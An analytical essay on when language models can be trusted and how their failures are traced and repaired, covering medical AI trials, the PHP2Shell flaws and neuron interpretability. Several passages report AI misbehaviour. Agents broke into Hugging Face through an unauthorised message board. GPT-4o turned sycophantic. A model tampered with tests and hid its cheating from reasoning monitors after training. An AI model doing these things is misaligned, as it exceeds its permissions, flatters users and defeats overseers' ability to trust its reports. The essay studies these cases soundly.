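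Repeating a request is a poor test of whether a language model's failure was bad luck. Suppose a model picks its words partly at random and, given a certain request, reveals another customer's address one time in 1,000. If the staff repeat the request after a leak, the second answer will almost certainly be fine, and they may conclude that they were unlucky. But the model will keep leaking an address about once in every thousand such requests, and the staff would have to repeat the request thousands of times to find this out.

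Durán's advice about masks is much better. People treat their own eyesight this way, trusting it less in fog than on a clear day. But the advice works only if people know which conditions matter. Anyone can see a mask, whereas the shop would often learn what kind of message causes a language model to make an error only after the error had done harm.

A good record can mislead when software is used under new conditions, as happened with the European rocket Ariane 5. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. But Ariane 5 flew differently, and on its first flight its horizontal speed produced a number too large for the space the program had reserved for it. The rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch.

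Durán admits that his conditions probably won't cover every case, and adds that rare grave errors are a problem for any theory of when to trust algorithms. Humphreys shows that a percentage of correct answers isn't enough to justify trust. But withdrawing all trust after one grave error would be too strict, since PostgreSQL had a fault in its strongest guarantee for nine years and shops were still right to use it. It often makes more sense to limit the damage a rare error can do. A few lines of ordinary code that reject any refund above the price paid would make the 50,000-euro mistake impossible, whatever the model decided. No equally simple rule can catch a false identification, so forensic experts want DNA evidence as well, and Durán worries about cases where they have none.

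### The dispute in medicine

Doctors have argued about trust without understanding for longer than programmers have. The philosopher Alex John London defended opaque medical AI in 2019, citing the familiar case of aspirin and also lithium, which doctors have used as a mood stabiliser for half a century without being certain why it works. He argues that patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor can explain it, and that choosing a simple system over an opaque one that diagnoses more accurately will harm some patients. Unless other benefits make up for this harm, he writes, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes his argument at length before disagreeing with it.

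The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in the same year that the choice is usually unnecessary because the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful variables, such as age, blood pressure and previous illnesses. On such data, simple models that people can read often do about as well as neural networks. They may even be more accurate, because researchers who can see how a model works can improve the data and try again. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would allow a black box only after someone has shown that no interpretable model can match it.

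The shop could often follow Rudin's advice. If a refund claim consists of a price, a date and a reason chosen from a menu, a page of rules is enough to decide it, and a language model adds only expense and uncertainty. The advice is harder to follow when customers write in their own words, because no interpretable model reads free text as well as a language model.

Hatherley and colleagues agree with London that opacity doesn't rule a system out, but they object that a system's accuracy helps patients only through what doctors do with its diagnoses. Doctors may ignore a system they don't understand, or follow it when they shouldn't. Suppose an opaque system is right about 95 patients in 100, and doctors can't tell which five diagnoses are wrong. An interpretable system is right about only 92, but it shows its reasons, so doctors spot and correct half of its eight mistakes. Then 96 patients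 get the right diagnosis, one more than with the opaque system.

This assumes that the doctors leave the correct diagnoses alone. There is good evidence that people find it hard to recognise wrong advice. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists, and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a much higher error rate than a real system would have, so these figures don't measure how often patients would be harmed. They do suggest that the doctor's ability to overrule the system is a weak safeguard.

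Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Half of the physicians had help from GPT-4, now an old model. They scored 76% and the others scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that the physicians had dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, or had written poor prompts, but didn't test either explanation.

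Hatherley and colleagues are right that accuracy alone doesn't settle whether to trust a model, but an explanation may not help. If a second program explains the model afterwards, its explanation may be wrong, and Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping anyone distinguish good advice from bad. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) prefers models that are interpretable by design, both to reliabilism and to explanations added afterwards. Researchers can compare patients whose doctors have such a model with patients whose doctors don't, to measure whether it improves the doctors' decisions.

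### A trial with 106,000 women

Swedish researchers tested an opaque system in breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with Transpara, a neural network that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10. In the Transpara group, two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

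Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. According to Sánchez, an earlier analysis found that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The percentages of cancers detected need some care. The researchers counted a cancer as missed if doctors diagnosed it after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They call these interval cancers. Sánchez gives the number of cancers that screening found per 1,000 women as 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without, and Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 and 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000. The detection rate is the cancers found at screening divided by all the cancers:

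with AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74%

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives later, or some may never have caused any trouble. The trial didn't measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether finding these cancers early helped.

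Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. However, the trial was mainly meant to check that AI didn't make things worse, and the researchers had set the limit at a 20% increase. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so the AI narrowly passed.

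This is the kind of evidence London has in mind, since nobody needed to explain why Transpara gave a particular mammogram a 10. The trial also addresses part of Hatherley and colleagues' objection, because it compared two complete ways of screening, including how the radiologists responded to the software's advice.

The trial was possible because readers ask the same question of every mammogram, the answer usually becomes clear in time, and the AI could be compared with an established procedure. The software also had to stay the same for long enough to be tested. The first women joined in April 2021 and the final results appeared in January 2026, by which time even this narrow tool had changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compares version 1.7, which the trial used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the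 cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. The trial's exact figures do not apply to the new version, but researchers could compare the two on old mammograms with known outcomes.

A supplier of language models may replace its main model several times in five years. People also use a language model for thousands of tasks, and testing it on one reveals little about how it does on the others. A single task can also differ from place to place. Durán mentions Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, which did well in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Some of the disagreement may reflect different medical customs rather than mistakes, but a hospital in Seoul still couldn't rely on the American record.

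The shop is in a better position than the supplier because it needs evidence about only one task. For a month, it could send half its claims, chosen at random, to a pinned version of the model and the other half to employees. A reviewer who didn't know whether the model or an employee had decided each claim could then check a sample from both groups. The trial would be too small to detect a one-in-a-million leak, but it would show whether the model decides ordinary claims about as well as the staff do. If the supplier withdraws that version, the shop can repeat the trial.

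## Tracing a failure to its cause and repairing it

The shop's trial would show how often the model decides claims wrongly, but not why. Suppose the reviewer notices that the model approved several worthless claims, all of which mentioned a lawyer. If ordinary code had made these decisions, a programmer could find the fault, correct it and have good reason to think it was gone. With a language model, the staff can make the mistake rarer in several ways, but they will find it much harder to know that they have removed it.

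### From a complaint to a regression test

Repairing a program usually takes four steps. Suppose the refund program has paid 50 euros to a customer who bought her jacket for 40.

The programmer first reproduces the fault by entering the same order in a test copy of the program and getting the same wrong refund. Then she removes details, such as the delivery address and the scarf in the same parcel, as long as the fault still appears. Security teams also depend on reproducing faults. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that the maintainers of the programming language PHP don't judge a report until one of them has tried to reproduce the problem. They get through a report fastest if it contains the smallest script that triggers the fault.

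Next she localises the fault, which means finding the part of the program responsible. The price is 40 when the program reads the order and 50 when it sends the payment, so the fault lies between those two points. Each further value she checks can halve the code left to search. If an older version worked, she can search the program's history in the same way. She tests the version midway between the working one and the current one, keeps the half that must contain the bad change, and repeats. For 1,000 changes, ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

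Suppose she finds a line that reads the list price instead of the price paid. She patches the line and adds the jacket order as a regression test, with 40 euros as the expected result.

The stored test covers only one order. She is confident about all the others because she knows the cause, and every discounted order went through that line.

Like Hans, Eline (2026) argues in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* that compilers are trustworthy because of this process. All the major compilers have bugs, but developers can reliably find and fix the ones people report, and users can be fairly sure those bugs won't return. According to Eline, developers can find and fix the bugs because a compiler is traditional software, and the bugs stay fixed because the community around it has engineering standards and many tests. With a language model, Eline writes, "You can't do fault localization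 to find which weights caused the issue", and even someone who found those weights couldn't adjust them.

Eline seems right about localisation, at least for now, but seems to overstate the rest slightly. Suppliers adjust weights all the time by training, but they can't reliably change the ones behind a particular mistake and know what else will change. They can also store prompts that caused problems and rerun them on every new model, but without knowing the cause, they can't tell which other prompts a passing result applies to.

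### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs about 70% of websites, and its developers had to go through these steps under pressure. On 21 October 2026 they released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in.

*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) traces a PHP vulnerability to a function about a dozen lines long. PHP limits the memory that each request can use. When a request went over the limit, this function interrupted whatever PHP was doing and jumped to the error handling. If PHP was halfway through building some data, the clean-up code could later read the unfinished data as if it were complete. An attacker could trigger this by sending a web form designed to exhaust the memory while PHP was building the data. The repaired version lets PHP finish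 what it is building and stops the request at the next safe point. Because functions throughout PHP allocate memory, the developers had to change 390 files.

The PHP flaw went unrepaired for years, even though the source code is public and people had noticed signs of the problem. Calif, the security firm that first demonstrated the danger, writes in *php2shell* that someone reported a seemingly harmless symptom in 2020. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer who was fixing something else found the first signs of the underlying problem in 2024. The security team drafted several repairs, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's extensions to PHP. The team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair, and nobody knew a way to exploit the flaw, so work stalled for months at a time. The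 Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

Funding was also limited, so the 2024 audit covered only the most critical parts of the code, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). People could inspect PHP, and some did, but the few who understood this part of it had neither the time nor a pressing enough reason to finish the work.

Researchers found the cause through AI-assisted audits. Calif began one on 30 July 2026 but didn't expect to find anything critical, because others had already audited PHP with AI. It found the flaw within days by asking questions prompted by the researcher Stefan Esser's 2004 discovery of an attack on the same memory limit. Calif reported the flaw on 11 August, OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and the fix was available ten weeks later.

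By the end of October, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that the world had largely avoided mass hacking, though many servers still lacked the patch. But *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a security company that traced 25 compromised servers to a campaign combining PHP2Shell with another flaw.

PHP also had more than 20,000 test files, and none had exposed the problem. *The wrong crash* (Bergmann, 2026) partly explains why. The other PHP2Shell flaw left a pointer (a stored memory address) to memory that PHP had released at the end of a request. The pointer did no harm until a later request in the same process used it, but the project's random testing ran only one request per input.

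Bergmann derived a general rule from the flaw: when a request ends, the data that PHP keeps must not contain any address in that request's memory. A program can check this after any request without knowing the correct output. Bergmann's checker correctly distinguished PHP versions with the known flaws from those without them. Two weeks after the October release, a test run crashed in an unexpected place, and the checker identified the variable at fault, which was in the time zone code. This was a new critical flaw, and PHP's developers fixed it on 19 November.

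Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that one of that day's patches closed a gap left by October's repair. Understanding a fault evidently doesn't guarantee that the first repair will be complete. But it let Bergmann look for other faults of the same kind, which a regression test for one input doesn't allow.

### From one engine to the whole fleet

Investigators of engine failures often can't reproduce the fault, because the engine is in pieces. They have to reconstruct it from what is left.

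On 4 November 2010, one of the four Rolls-Royce Trent 900 engines on Qantas Flight 32 blew apart shortly after the Airbus A380 took off from Singapore with 469 people on board. In what engineers call an uncontained failure, fragments broke through the engine's casing. They damaged the wing and cut wiring, but the crew landed safely. Other fragments fell on the Indonesian island of Batam, where investigators asked residents to help them find missing parts of a turbine disc.

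The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the broken disc back to a short pipe that carried oil to the engine's bearings. According to its 2013 final report, the factory had bored out the end of the pipe off centre, which left the wall too thin on one side. In service, a fatigue crack grew through the thin wall, and oil leaked into a hot part of the engine and caught fire. The fire weakened the connection between the disc and its shaft until the disc came loose. Hot gas kept driving the disc, and without the shaft to hold it back, it sped up until it burst.

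The investigators identified the pipe within about a month, long before they had explained everything else. Rolls-Royce then told airlines to measure the same pipe in every engine of that type, and Europe's aviation regulator made the inspection compulsory. Airlines removed engines with unacceptable pipes from service. Rolls-Royce also changed the engine's control software to shut the engine down before a loose disc could reach a dangerous speed, even if the oil fire started for some other reason.

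The engine type had passed its certification tests, but those tests couldn't reveal a badly bored pipe in an engine built later. As with PHP, people had noticed part of the problem but hadn't acted on it in time. The investigators found that Rolls-Royce had learned before the accident that some of these parts didn't match the drawings, but had underestimated the size of the error and left them in service.

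Only some engines had the thin wall, so somebody had to measure each one. Every copy of a language model has the same weights, which would make repair easier if anyone could find the fault. A supplier could correct a hosted model for all its users at once, but people who had downloaded an open-weight model would keep the old copy until they replaced it.

### Learning from a failure that involves a language model

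Schliesser argues that language models make it harder to learn from disasters by tracing their causes. He takes the example of air crashes from George Smith, a philosopher who was also a specialist in turbine failures. Aircraft carry flight recorders so that investigators can work backwards from a crash, but investigators may still have to reassemble the wreckage. If a language model contributes to an accident, investigators can show what effect its output had, but Schliesser doubts that they can be confident which instructions or internal states led to that output. If they can't, they won't know what to change, and the next accident may have the same cause.

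Smith also observed that investigators sometimes guard against a possible cause of a crash just because they can't rule it out. This is sensible for an engine when the possible causes are few enough to manage. With a language model, almost any feature of the prompt or the training might have contributed to the failure, and nobody can guard against all of them.

A firm can store every prompt, answer and action, so Schliesser's further claim that language models have no equivalent of a flight recorder is too pessimistic about what can be recorded outside the model. Investigators who can still use the same model can also run it again, which they cannot do with a crashed aeroplane. The shop could submit a suspicious claim 20 times as it stands and 20 times without the sentence about the lawyer. If the model pays the claim 19 times with the sentence and once without it, the sentence is almost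 certainly responsible.

This meets part of the test that commenters on Schliesser's post proposed, which is whether experts can reconstruct the cause of a failure. But it finds the cause in the customer's message, not in the model. The staff still wouldn't know whether "my brother is a judge" has the same effect, or which part of the training made the model so cautious. Some researchers hope to answer these questions by examining the network's internal parts.

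### Two failures in 2025

The software around a model sometimes causes faults that seem to come from the model itself. In August 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. In a September postmortem, the company attributed the problem to three overlapping bugs, none of them in the weights.

One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected under 1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. The second, a faulty server setting, occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. The third was in the compiler that prepared the model's code for Google's chips. An operation that should have picked out the most probable tokens sometimes returned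 the wrong ones, depending on factors such as which other operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic took weeks to work this out. Its benchmarks hadn't shown the problem clearly, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, which made the complaints hard to reproduce. Once the engineers had found the causes, they used conventional repairs. They corrected the routing, withdrew the faulty setting, replaced the compiler-dependent operation with an exact one, and added tests for unexpected characters. The compiler fault is almost exactly the kind Eline has in mind, although users experienced it as a language model behaving strangely.

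OpenAI had a different kind of failure that April, when an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI explained in its postmortem that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One was an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought the changes together had probably weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's benchmarks and in trials with users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

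This explanation is plausible and gave OpenAI something to test. But it traces the failure only to the training recipe, much like tracing an engine failure to a change in the factory's procedures. To confirm it, OpenAI would have to train versions with and without each change and compare them. Five changes that may affect each other would require 2⁵ = 32 training runs, one for each combination, whereas a programmer can try 32 versions of a refund function in seconds.

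Both companies had received similar complaints that their models had got worse. Anthropic could point to faulty code, but OpenAI could identify only a likely combination of influences. It therefore makes sense to check the software around the model first, because a conventional repair may be possible there.

### Messages and written reasoning as evidence

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and agents (models that use other software to carry out tasks) leave records of their actions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what three outside researchers found when they investigated.

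The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they had set up an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Investigators can establish events like these from records of messages and actions, much as they would from a flight recorder.

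METR was more cautious about the motive. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. Motive is hard to establish because a message about a plan is direct evidence that agents discussed it, but only indirect evidence of why they adopted it. Neither kind of record can show which part of the agents' training made them likely to behave this way.

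Even so, written reasoning often makes diagnosis much easier. SusanC, a commenter on Schliesser's post, was testing a model that was supposed to reject unsuitable stories, and it let through some in which characters were attracted to each other. According to its reasoning, the instructions were about explicit sex, and the stories contained none. The fault was in the instructions, and SusanC could see how to rewrite them. If the shop's model wrote "this customer has a lawyer, so refusing is risky", the staff would know within minutes which possible cause to check first.

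They should still test it by removing the sentence about the lawyer, because the reasoning may leave out the real cause. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

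Both models are old now, and newer ones may do better or worse. The hinted questions also needed little working, and models may have to write down more of what matters when a task takes many steps. But the figures show why an investigator can't rule out a cause just because the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. A mention of a lawyer is a good lead, but the lawyer may have influenced the decision without being mentioned.

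### What a supplier or user can change

Four kinds of repair are available when a language model keeps making a mistake, and people often combine them.

The quickest repair is usually rollback, or returning to an earlier version. If an update introduced the fault, rollback is the closest thing to a guaranteed repair, because it restores the old weights exactly. But the old version has its own faults, perhaps including a milder form of the same one. GPT-4o's predecessors, for example, had flattered people too. Rollback also loses whatever the update improved. It doesn't help if the fault was there from the start, and users of a hosted model can roll back only while the supplier still offers the old version.

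Changing the instructions is nearly as quick, and users can do it themselves. The shop could add "Ignore any mention of lawyers" to its prompt. The model might then treat these claims correctly but still give in to customers who threaten to call a newspaper. It might also start ignoring a lawyer's letter that contains relevant evidence. A new rule in a program takes effect whenever its condition holds, but an instruction to a language model is one more input, which the model may give too little weight or apply too widely.

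Retraining changes the weights themselves. The supplier could train the model on thousands of claims that mention lawyers, with the right decision for each. If the new version then decided 300 fresh claims of this kind without an error, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1% on its error rate for such claims. That would be an improvement on a model that had paid every one of them. But the test would cover only similar claims, and the retraining might have changed decisions that have nothing to do with lawyers.

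D. S. Battistoli, another commenter on Schliesser's post, gives the example of a recruiting system that Amazon trained on past applications, which learned to mark down CVs containing words associated with women. Amazon had a good idea of which data had caused the bias, but repeatedly adjusting and retraining the system didn't remove it, and the company eventually abandoned the project. The system was not a modern language model, but the case shows that knowing roughly where a fault came from may not be enough to remove it. By contrast, a programmer who finds the line that reads the list price can correct it directly.

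The last option is to leave the model unchanged and put a filter around it. The filter might be a few lines of code that send every claim containing the word "lawyer" to an employee, or a second model that looks for threats of any kind. If it catches 95% of the claims that would fool the main model, and the shop receives 200 of these a month, ten still get through. The 95% rate holds only while customers keep writing as they did when the staff measured it.

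Repairs can also damage the evidence needed to judge them. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that cheated on programming tasks, for example by tampering with the tests instead of solving the problem. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat. After enough training that penalised these statements, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Anyone who judged the repair by reading the reasoning would have thought it had worked.

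## Looking inside a language model

Removing the sentence about the lawyer can show the shop's staff that it mattered, but not what in the model responded to it. Interpretability researchers try to answer such questions by studying the numbers a network computes as it runs. For years, most of them thought that a network's smallest parts were too tangled to interpret, but in late 2026 several groups published evidence that most of these parts are fairly easy to label. Labels may help people guess what else could trigger the mistake, but they don't let anyone work out the model's next decision, as a programmer could for ordinary software by reading its code.

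### Weights, neurons and activations

After training, a model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations, the numbers it computes from a particular text, change with every token. The weights correspond roughly to the code of an ordinary program, and the activations to the values of the program's variables while it runs.

For each token, a list of numbers called the residual stream passes from layer to layer, and each layer adds to those numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses a list of 4,096 numbers. One part of each layer, called attention, carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The rest of the layer is mainly neurons.

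A neuron in a model of this type computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, *g* and *u*, and combines them into a single activation, *a*:

a = u × g / (1 + e^(−g))

It then adds *a* × *w* to the residual stream, where *w* is that neuron's list of 4,096 weights. The sum *g* works as a gate. When *u* is −3, the activation is about −5.3 if *g* is 2 but only 0.1 if *g* is −5, so in the second case the neuron adds almost nothing.

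A negative activation adds the reverse of *w*, which may favour quite different words from those *w* favours. Researchers therefore often study a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and call them its two poles. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and larger models have more than a million.

### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things. The most famous one, in an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept by a combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a simple example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Ten thousand neurons can form about 50 million such pairs, but a label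 for any single neuron would be useless because each neuron belongs to many pairs.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023 that seemed to confirm this. Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small model from 0 to 14 for how well a person could interpret them. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't come up with any hypothesis. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

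Researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts mixed together in a language model's activations. It converts the activations for each token into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Nearly all the features are zero for any given token. Researchers hoped each feature would stand for one concept, and they did find features for the Golden Gate Bridge, immunology and errors in code.

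*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several drawbacks of the method that were clear by 2025. The reconstruction is imperfect, and nobody can interpret what it leaves out. One concept may split into several features, or a general feature may fail to respond to cases that a narrower one covers, as when an "animal" feature doesn't respond to dogs because a "dog" feature does. Tools that learn from labelled examples often did better at practical tasks. Researchers who want to follow a model through its training also need extra computation to keep the autoencoder up to date.

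### Back to neurons

Arora and colleagues, from the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, tested whether neurons were really so hard to use. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of sentences, such as "The parents", and measured how much higher it scored "are" than "is". Then they ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this difference, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set all the others to their average activation. If *m* is the difference between the two scores, the share of it that survives is

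faithfulness = (m_kept − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where *m_none* is the difference when every neuron is at its average. If the full model favours "are" by 4 points, the chosen neurons alone favour it by 3.8, and the averaged model has no preference, faithfulness is 0.95. About 200 neurons were enough to bring it close to 1, roughly as few as the number of autoencoder features needed for the same job. Earlier comparisons had used the neurons' combined output instead of their individual activations, and Arora and colleagues found that this required about 100 times as many parts.

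Choosing between "is" and "are" is an easy case, but the same researchers also traced a two-step question, in which the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step, from city to state, and could change the answer by altering those neurons' activations.

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped discover the circuit in an old image classifier that introduced the idea of superposition. In that circuit, information about cars seemed to be hidden among neurons for dogs. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading, because no later part of the network recovers the supposedly hidden information. The classifier also had design faults that made its last layers messy. Ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost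 none to at least 99%.

Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. About 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things started with a single idea and broadened during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

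Cammarata admits that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one job. A neuron that fires strongly for the Titanic also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. One could count these as three jobs or, more generously, as one job with some offshoots. The essay is offered as a working hypothesis, so the figure is best taken as a rough estimate.

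*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper of 10 November, gives stronger evidence for the claim through experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. The experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in each layer. The researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations, set the rest to zero, and found that the model's loss, the average penalty for its predictions, rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, this increase would lower the typical probability of the right token from about 13.5% to 12.8%.

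Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in ordinary language. Using a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test. Few random passages mention Colorado, so the label "Colorado" would score well even if the neuron also fired for Utah.

In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone this way. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, which suggests that the descriptions capture what drives the neurons. Some neurons have more than one use, however. One for Colorado also has a rare use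 connected with tornadoes.

### One neuron and two Johns

Anthropic published a two-part study on 23 November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that earlier researchers paid too much attention to what makes a neuron fire and too little to what it adds to the output.

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to find out what a neuron adds. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the J-lens in July. It uses calculus to estimate which words the model would become more likely to produce if the numbers inside it changed slightly. Shone and Dunlap's clearest example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B.

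Suppose the prompt describes a well-known password-cracking program and stops just before its name, John the Ripper. Layer by layer, attention carries information about passwords to the last token, where the model predicts the next token. By layer 28, the residual stream there opens the neuron's gate. The neuron's other sum is negative, so its activation is negative too, and it adds a multiple of −*w*. This raises the score for "John", and after the remaining layers, "John" gets a higher probability than it would have had without this neuron.

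If the prompt is a question about the author of the fourth Gospel, the earlier layers process quite different material, but the same neuron again adds a multiple of −*w*. A researcher who looked only at the prompts would conclude that the neuron mixes computer security with the Bible, but in both cases its effect on the output is to add "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

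Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This finding concerns what a neuron adds on one occasion, not how many uses it has across different texts, so it doesn't directly confirm Cammarata's 90%. It also depends on the J-lens being accurate. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the lens averages over many positions in a text, some of which are noisy enough to corrupt the average. They have built a version that mostly discards the noisy positions.

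Neuron 2,760 doesn't store the name of the password cracker, either. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still interpret them, but there was no single place to correct the fact. Switching off neuron 2,760 might leave the password answer unchanged, because other neurons also make "John" more likely. It might also make the answer about the Gospel slightly less certain.

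### How many neurons, and on which texts?

Goodfire tested only one model to see how few neurons it needs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the same measurement for 23 open-weight models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It gives the number of neurons each model had to keep for each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons needed still rose, because larger models have so many more of them.

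| Family | Number of weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also found that Goodfire's own model looks less sparse when the neurons are counted differently. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%.

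The inneratom-ai group also studied the router, the part of a mixture-of-experts model that decides which experts process a token. In two such models, neurons looked very selective when the researchers examined only the tokens that the router had sent them. But the neurons looked almost as selective when the researchers grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand. The group hasn't tried this on Goodfire's model and warns that the result may not carry over.

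None of this refutes Cammarata, because each neuron could still have one clear function even if a model needs 286,000 of them for a token. But at one second per label, a person would need more than three days without sleep to read the labels for the neurons behind a single token of the largest Gemma model. In practice, people would have to use another language model to read them.

Nordfors (2026) disagrees with Cammarata more directly in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, writing that a neuron is "rarely a detector of one single thing". Nordfors asked Qwen3.8-27B to name the pattern and the subject of a text about an ecosystem that collapses when stress passes a critical level. The model identified the pattern as a critical transition and the subject as ecology. Nordfors then zeroed the roughly 4% of neurons associated with tipping points. The model still identified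 the subject as ecology, but now named the pattern as the Dunning-Kruger effect, people's tendency to overrate their own ability. Zeroing the same number of random neurons didn't have this effect.

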